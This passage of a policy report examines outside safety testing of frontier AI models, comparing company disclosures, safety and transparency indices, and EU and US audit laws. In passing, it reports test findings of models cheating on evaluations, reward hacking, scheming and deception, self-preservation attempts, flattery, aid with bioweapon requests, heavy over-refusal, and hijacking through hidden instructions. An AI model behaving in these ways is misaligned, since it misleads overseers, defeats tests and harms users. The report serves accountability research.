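| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming, manipulation | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Reached the company's own alert threshold for hacking |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, loss of control | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio | "High risk" in biology and chemistry without safeguards |
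| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, deception | None named | More deception and manipulation than before |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, apart from a hacking score presented as an achievement | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None named | None |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None | None named | None |

An empty row doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, only that it published none.

The institute doesn't score how soon after a release each document appeared, so its record can't be used to tell which companies publish on time. The record does show some differences in timing and detail. OpenAI's outside tests finished after staff had already been using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before broad internal use. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, although it described the changes. It referred readers to a report on the previous model for details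 of its methods.

Google writes its own summary of what outside testers found and has the final say on it, as OpenAI does for its system cards. Meta didn't specify what its testers could publish.

The institute also found no mention of independent experts checking a company's own safety tests for any of the nine models. This makes Anthropic look worse than it was, because METR had reviewed the company's risk report on its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's safety framework promises more outside reviews of such reports. But reviewing the evidence doesn't necessarily involve rerunning the tests, and the institute recorded no promise from any of the companies to let outsiders rerun them and publish whether the results matched.

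Z.ai's answers show why claims of outside testing deserve little weight when the testers are unnamed. In 2025 the company, then called Zhipu AI, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests, but added that it "intend[ed]" to share the model and preferred not to identify the testers. It also said it had promised to reproduce an independent report without redactions. In 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5. The two answers are about different models, so both may be true, but outsiders cannot check the first.

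### What the indices measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of this work took place at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much 13 companies disclose about their models and business. It was still the latest edition when Brazil's Exame covered it in October 2026.

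| Index | How it scores companies | Selected results | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Seven experts grade six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33, on a scale up to 4.3 | Whether companies' statements are true; good or bad practice that leaves no public trace |
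| Framework ratings, December 2025 | Researchers score each document on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic 34%, median 18%, Cohere 8% | Whether companies keep their commitments |
| Transparency index, December 2025 | Researchers check 100 kinds of disclosure | IBM 95, average 40, Meta 31, xAI 14 | Whether the disclosed practices are safe |

The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the indicators within an area and keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how much the experts disagreed, or whether a different panel would still find a gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

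The institute surveyed all nine companies, and the five that answered took the top five places. Z.ai came fifth, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so Z.ai may have come fifth only because it answered. The survey doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the other four companies that answered also published far more about their tests. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could reject that policy and still be open about its tests.

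Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low partly because this is a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by copying their rivals' commitments. The weakest areas included plans for finding unknown risks and definitions of how much risk a company would accept.

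Anthropic's framework ranks first in both this study and the institute's index, but the two rankings aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

The transparency index covers far more than safety, including training data, energy use and customers. Only five of its 100 indicators are in the group on risks. A company could miss all five and still score 95, so IBM's score doesn't show that it tests its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

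The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, about where it had been in 2023. According to the 2025 report, part of the fall came from making several indicators stricter and adding companies, such as xAI, that scored very badly. Some companies also put in less effort. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

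Some of the decline in transparency scores came from developers disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but the scores alone don't show how much of that fall came from the new criteria.

### What silence reveals

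Economists argue that a company might publish even a mediocre result because customers would assume a worse one if it stayed silent. Suppose a developer's model has a safety score of 90, 60 or 30, each equally likely. The developer can hide the score but can't falsify it, and publishing is free. Customers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all developers that stay silent. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume a score of 60, so a developer with a 90 would publish. The average among the remaining developers would then be 45, so a developer with a 60 would publish too.

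If everyone knows that every developer has tested its model, then most of them will publish:

1. If all developers stayed silent, customers would judge each of them at 60, the average of 90, 60 and 30. A developer with a 90 would do better by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Customers then know that a silent developer has a 60 or a 30, and judge it at 45. A developer with a 60 now does better by publishing too.
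3. Only developers with a 30 are left, so silence reveals a 30.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It implies that sceptical customers could learn the truth without a law forcing companies to publish.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument can fail when outsiders don't know whether a company has any information to hide. Suppose only half of developers test their models, and outsiders can't tell which half. Of six typical developers, three haven't tested, and the other three have scores of 90, 60 and 30. The developers with a 90 and a 60 publish. This leaves four silent: the one with a 30, and the three that haven't tested, whose models would score 60 on average. Customers judge all four at

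(3 × 60 + 30) / 4 = 52.5

The developer that scored 30 gains 22.5 points by not publishing, because customers can't distinguish it from the three developers that never ran the test, and they judge all four at 52.5. The developer that scored 60 still publishes, because 60 is higher than 52.5. The three that didn't test are judged 7.5 points too low, since their models would average 60.

The more developers are known to test, the harder it is for a developer to hide a bad result by staying silent. If 90% of them tested, the same calculation would give a figure of 37.5 for silent developers.

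The public needs proof that a test took place as well as its results. An evaluator could announce that it has started work on a model, or a developer could file its test plan with an outsider. If no result followed, readers would have good reason to suspect a bad one. They can't draw that inference if the contract is secret, or if the company can withdraw without an announcement, as METR allowed for its Frontier Risk Report.

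The model does not account for developers who exaggerate or choose a flattering test, or for the many customers who never notice that a result is missing. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that developers' official reports are truthful. Even so, its experts behaved much like the model's sceptical customers. For risk assessment, they gave an F to the four companies that had published almost nothing and a D- to xAI, which had published a few tests, including some unflattering results.

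### Which incentives have evidence behind them

A developer that discloses a problem risks a bad headline that a silent rival avoids. After OpenAI let METR publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, Transformer ran a headline saying the model "cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it". It is unclear whether such headlines make companies publish less, since OpenAI announced further work with METR five months later.

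There is better evidence that public attention can make companies disclose more. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies for reports and scored them. Wan and colleagues say that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company assessed in both 2023 and 2024 revealed something new. The effect didn't last for all of them. AI21 Labs, for example, later disclosed less about energy and compute.

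Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. This explanation fits the scores but remains a conjecture. The five companies might also have scored similarly because they have similar secrets to protect.

The need to win sales could lead developers to publish more or less. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions before buying than individual users do. However, the index doesn't show that customers' questions caused the disclosures. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers suggested that companies advertise their products as safer than others even though they hardly differ on the largest risks.

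A developer might also gain from publishing alarming results, because a model that can break into computer networks sounds like a powerful product. Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The claim may have attracted customers, but it was not necessarily marketing, since AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking.

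A company can also lose sales by saying its models are dangerous, because a government may believe it and restrict them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say whether Anthropic's own publications led to the order.

A stock-market listing gives a company a reason to disclose, since investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market filing that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which it had denied in August 2026. The filing may have forced it to be more careful. But METR had published its own assessment in the meantime, and Anthropic's research had continued to speed up, so this one case can't show which of these explains the change.

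Lawsuits may discourage publication. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. A published report of a known weakness could help a family prove that the company had been warned. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to oppose publication, but the claims don't show that any company has withheld a safety result because of them.

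Fear of lawsuits may also explain why companies disclose so little about training data, one of the most opaque topics in the transparency index. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. But companies also keep training data secret from competitors, and it is unclear from the index which motive matters more. IBM disclosed far more than the others, so these motives don't force every company into secrecy.

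Legal risk can also affect how companies word their commitments. If a developer violates its own safety framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, which is a reason to promise very little. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They think this may be a pragmatic response to technical uncertainty, and their ratings don't establish that fear of fines caused the cautious wording.

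There is firmer evidence that developers withhold results to keep information from rivals, because Anthropic gave this as a reason for redacting METR's November report. This motive can also hide respectable results. Suppose that publishing a score helps competitors so much that the developer loses the equivalent of 20 points. A developer with a score of 90 still publishes, because it keeps 70. A developer with a 60 would keep only 40, which is less than the 45 it gets by staying silent and being grouped with developers that scored 30. Customers then can't tell an average model from a dangerous one, even if they know that both developers tested. Robert Verrecchia analysed this effect of disclosure costs in 1983.

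### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some control over what the public learns, because anyone with suitable computers can test the model. For example, METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 without DeepSeek's involvement. In the disclosure model, a developer no longer benefits from withholding a score of 30 once an outsider measures and publishes it.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests in which the AI safety company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to process. Attackers took control of an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan had developed other benchmarks with Nvidia, but this result suggests that the relationship did not make its testing lenient.

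Developers that release their models' weights differ widely in what else they disclose. Among these developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 in the transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Outsiders who download a model can't see what it was trained on or what the company's own tests found, and they get the weights only after release. Some developers may rely on outsiders to do tests they should have done before release, though the low scores could equally reflect small safety teams or different priorities.

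### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way to address the problem of companies reporting on themselves. They published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models that summer. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already on sale. Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's API, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

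Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation attempts and help with misuse. It reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they cooperated much more readily with simulated requests for help with serious crimes, including developing biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

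OpenAI tested how Claude models handled conflicting instructions and jailbreaks, how accurately they stated facts, and whether they schemed. The models did well on conflicting instructions but generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes. Neither approach is clearly better, because a model that refuses to answer most questions is accurate but not very useful.

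Findings are most credible when they go against the interests of the company reporting them. Anthropic, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by saying that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models. A company's criticism of a rival calls for more caution, but it is easier to check than a developer's claims about an unreleased model, because the rival can rerun the tests and object.

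Competitors have other reasons to tone down their criticism of each other. Each company knew that the other would soon publish a report on its models, and both benefit if the public thinks the industry is responsible. Each had developed its tests mainly on its own models, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how well a test suited the other company's model.

The exercise also couldn't answer questions that depended on internal records, such as whether OpenAI's training had rewarded deception. A company is a poor choice to inspect a rival's records, because it would learn the rival's trade secrets.

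The Future of Life Institute's records don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic made a routine of testing each other's models. In June 2026, the institute did not list Anthropic among the outside testers of GPT-5.5 or OpenAI among those of Claude Opus 4.7. But it recorded only tests done before release, so it could have missed a repeat on models already on sale.

### Whether the rankings reward paperwork

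One objection to all three indices is that they reward companies for writing documents. A company with a good communications team could publish a long framework, answer every survey and outrank a careful company that says little. Some evidence supports this objection. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies' scores depend considerably on the effort they put into their submissions. Anthropic's framework had the highest rating in December 2025, but Anthropic later replaced its promise to pause development unilaterally with a weaker one that depends on what its competitors do.

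Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents commit them to, and that the ratings measure whether commitments are present, not how good they are. They argue that the ratings are still useful because each comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. One company's specific promise also undermines a competitor's claim that such a promise is impractical. If a company later weakens its wording, outsiders can see the change, as they did with Anthropic.

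Wan and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that transparency is a public good in itself because customers, journalists and governments need information to hold companies to account. This is a good reason to measure disclosure, but it doesn't make the score a measure of safety.

The Future of Life Institute tries to assess how companies behave as well as what they disclose. For risk assessment, it counts only tests that companies have carried out, not those they have promised. It also uses models' scores on safety benchmarks. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though the company's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable. They gave Alibaba Cloud credit for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it may undervalue things that are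 hard to document, such as safety culture.

The objection is therefore strongest against treating a high score as proof that a company is safe, and weaker as a defence of companies that publish nothing. DeepSeek and Mistral may run better tests than their grades suggest, but customers have no evidence of this, and the companies could easily provide some.

Testing how models behave can correct some of the errors that come from judging companies by their documents. It also shows the limits of giving each company a single grade. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden instructions, while the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases on tests of reward hacking. A customer choosing between models would learn more from those two results than from Google DeepMind's overall grade of C.

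## What laws and government agreements require

Reputational and competitive pressures do not oblige developers to publish anything about their tests. Europe and several American states now require some disclosure, but few of their rules require developers to let outsiders examine their models or conduct. As of early December 2026, the closest thing to such a rule in force was a European code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

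### The rules side by side

The tables are current as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was then still a bill before the US Congress, and its row describes the July 2026 text.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes for companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, with two exceptions | The developer | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
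| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No | The developer, if it uses one | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes, an annual audit | The developer | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | Whoever commissions the audit | SB 813's rules due by January 2028 |
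| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | No, a voluntary promise | Not specified | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Annual audit for large developers; continuing assessment too for very large ones | The developer, from a licensed list for assessments | Not law |

| Instrument | Evaluator's access | What the developer must publish | What it may withhold | Maximum penalty |
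|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | After release: the strongest version, the one with fewest safeguards, and chains of thought | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | No rule | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with reasons | $1 million per violation |
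| RAISE Act | No rule | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 | Set by the law | Much the same, plus audit results | Much the same | $3 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No rule | Nothing; designated auditors report their methods and funding to the state | Auditors may redact similar details, with reasons | Loss of designation under SB 813 |
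| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | Framework, model reports, and redacted audit and assessment reports | Trade secrets, safeguards and security-sensitive details, with reasons | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; $1 million for breaking the audit and disclosure rules |

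The $3 million figure for Illinois is less certain than the rest because it comes from a news aggregator, Particle News (*Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*).

### Europe's code and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter goes further than the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

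Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

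The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates. But the developer applies it partly based on its own tests, which an outside evaluator would have checked. The exception for developers that look for an evaluator and find none could become routine if evaluators remain scarce.

The Code gives more rights to evaluators who test a model after release. Signatories must give some of them free access, and may not retaliate against them legally or technically for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as those on user data and disclosure. Signatories can't delay publication by more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason, such as that publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication. The Code's limit doesn't apply to contracts for testing before release, which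 is when most of the disputes over publication have arisen.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how it uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so in the report.

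The law also protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain colleagues, such as their managers. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they can safely tell, so it would offer limited help to an OpenAI employee who wanted to correct something METR had been told.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois law follow the same pattern. The Illinois law shares its definitions and thresholds with the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to Illinois within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

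Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

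An auditor who checks compliance checks only whether the company did what it promised in its framework. A developer that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and misses one test would get a worse audit than a developer that says only that it "may consider" such tests and runs none. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases like "may consider" are common in these frameworks, and an audit requirement gives companies another reason to use them.

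### California's designated auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

The second law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating auditors and procedures for withdrawing designation by 1 January 2028. A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but the fees cannot depend on the result. An auditor that redacts its annual report to the state must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The agency must also convene working groups that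 include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help set the standards. The engineers know the systems best, but they will be helping to write standards for the auditors who assess their own employers.

The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. An early version would have encouraged it by having courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified the model that caused an injury (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. That is better for injured people, since auditors can make mistakes, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

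Virginia's law on verification organisations also imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to adopt other measures, such as internal controls. It is not legally binding, and it does not specify what the auditor or evaluator should examine, how much access they should get or whether anyone should publish the results.

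A company could therefore comply with the Accord by hiring an evaluator and never releasing the report. The wording covers both SecureBio's review for Anthropic, which can't be published without Anthropic's approval, and METR's work there, whose publication Anthropic can't veto. Meta, which had refused to sign the European code, did at least promise outside review under the Accord.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

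The most detailed scheme is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The scheme has two levels of outside review.

A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The definition would include a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and had $100 million in annual revenue, which is below California's revenue threshold for large developers.

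A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This review would cover internal use as well as released models, and would work as follows:

1. The verifier gets timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Its report has to describe any important limits on this access.
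2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and to the Commerce Department at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The verifier has another seven to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general think a redaction goes too far, they can ask the department to review it. The department can read the full report to decide.

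These rules would remove much of the control developers now have. A very large developer could not keep a bad assessment from the government, which would receive it the same day. Anthropic could probably still have cited trade secrecy to redact METR's evidence about how AI speeds up research. But an official could have checked whether each deletion was justified, which no outsider with authority over Anthropic did in November. The department could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much as the second technicians did in Gujarat.

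The standard verifiers would apply is weaker than the procedure. The bill counts risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to the economy and has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is only $50 million, so the model passes easily, although few people would accept a one-in-20 chance of a disaster. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would be harmed.

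The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI with little human involvement.

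The rewrite also matters for Illinois because the July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

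### When an outside test contradicts the developer's own

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has signed the European code and is two weeks from launching a model in Europe and the United States. In the developer's own tests, the model barely helped novices plan work with a dangerous virus. An outside evaluator using better prompts then finds that the model doubles novices' success rate.

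In California, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state about the test before launch, because a worrying score is not a "critical safety incident", which generally involves actual harm, stolen weights or a model out of control. When it launches the model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the outside test if the framework provided for it. If the evaluator worked under a separate arrangement, the developer might argue that it can leave the result out. But it would probably break the law if it announced that testing had found the model gave no meaningful help with viruses, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

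The answer will be much the same in New York and Illinois from January 2027. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer handled the conflicting result as its framework requires, but perhaps not until months after the model's launch.

In Europe the developer would have to tell the regulator much more. The Code calls for it to send the EU's AI Office a report, normally by launch, with the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators (subject to confidentiality) and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The public might see only a summary. The developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and shouldn't launch if it decides the risk is not.

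The Accord and California's two auditor laws would require it to tell nobody.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to publish the results of every risk assessment made under its framework, and could not knowingly give a false impression of them. If its licensed verifier concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to propose a fix, and the verifier another seven to give its opinion. These periods total 21 days, so the developer could launch a week before the opinion was due. The government could stop the launch only if the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The verifier would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of identifying it.

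### Whether audits should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory audits can point out that the current terms vary widely, even for a single evaluator such as METR, and that this makes its reports hard to compare. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access for auditors and of information for readers. Readers would also know that a review had taken place, so a developer that withheld a bad result could no longer be mistaken for one that had never tested.

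A law can also partly protect evaluators from retaliation. A developer that is legally required to admit an outside evaluator can't respond to a harsh report by ending outside review. It can still hire a milder auditor the next year, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose. The federal bill offsets this somewhat through its licences. A verifier would lose its licence if it cleared safeguards that proved inadequate, but could keep it if it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though it may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

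In the debate over AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and said that a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition answered that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. His comparison with financial auditing supports Bennett's argument as much as his own, since financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules and AI auditors have no equivalent.

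The strength of her objection depends on what the auditor has to certify. Records can usually show whether a company ran the tests it promised before a launch, but careful experts disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate against a model that might deceive its testers. Illinois mainly requires findings of the first kind, and I think the case for requiring them is already good. The FRONTIER Act also requires findings of the second kind. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because methods will change. That flexibility is valuable, but until the methods improve, readers should treat a verifier's conclusion as an informed opinion and look at the evidence behind it.

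There may also be too few auditors, and the drafters of these rules seem to have expected a shortage. Illinois delays its audits by a year, the European code excuses developers that look for an outside tester and can't find one, and the FRONTIER Act's deadline for assessments starts only when a licensed verifier has room for a client. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His rival bill would have the National Security Agency examine models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This might handle classified threats better, but it would give the public less independent evidence, and a government reviewer may itself want to use a model that is good at hacking.

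Finally, audits can become a formality. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) adds that a paper she co-wrote warned of capture and of rules that shield large companies from competitors. It also noted that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. The audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act may miss those harms too, because both centre on frameworks for catastrophic risk.

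### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no fine or court judgment over outside evaluation seems to have been publicly reported under any of these laws. Only SB 53 and the European rules had been in force long enough for a violation to be likely, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, not under a law about testing.

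For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for a single fine is $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in Europe (3%). Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking the audit rules for 30 days could cost $30 million. Defying an emergency order to restrict a model could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

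Even if Congress passed the July text, the federal rules would take time to have any effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August, and existing large developers would have until March 2028 to hire their first auditors. Assessments by licensed verifiers could start as late as a year after the first suitable licence is issued, possibly in the second half of 2028.
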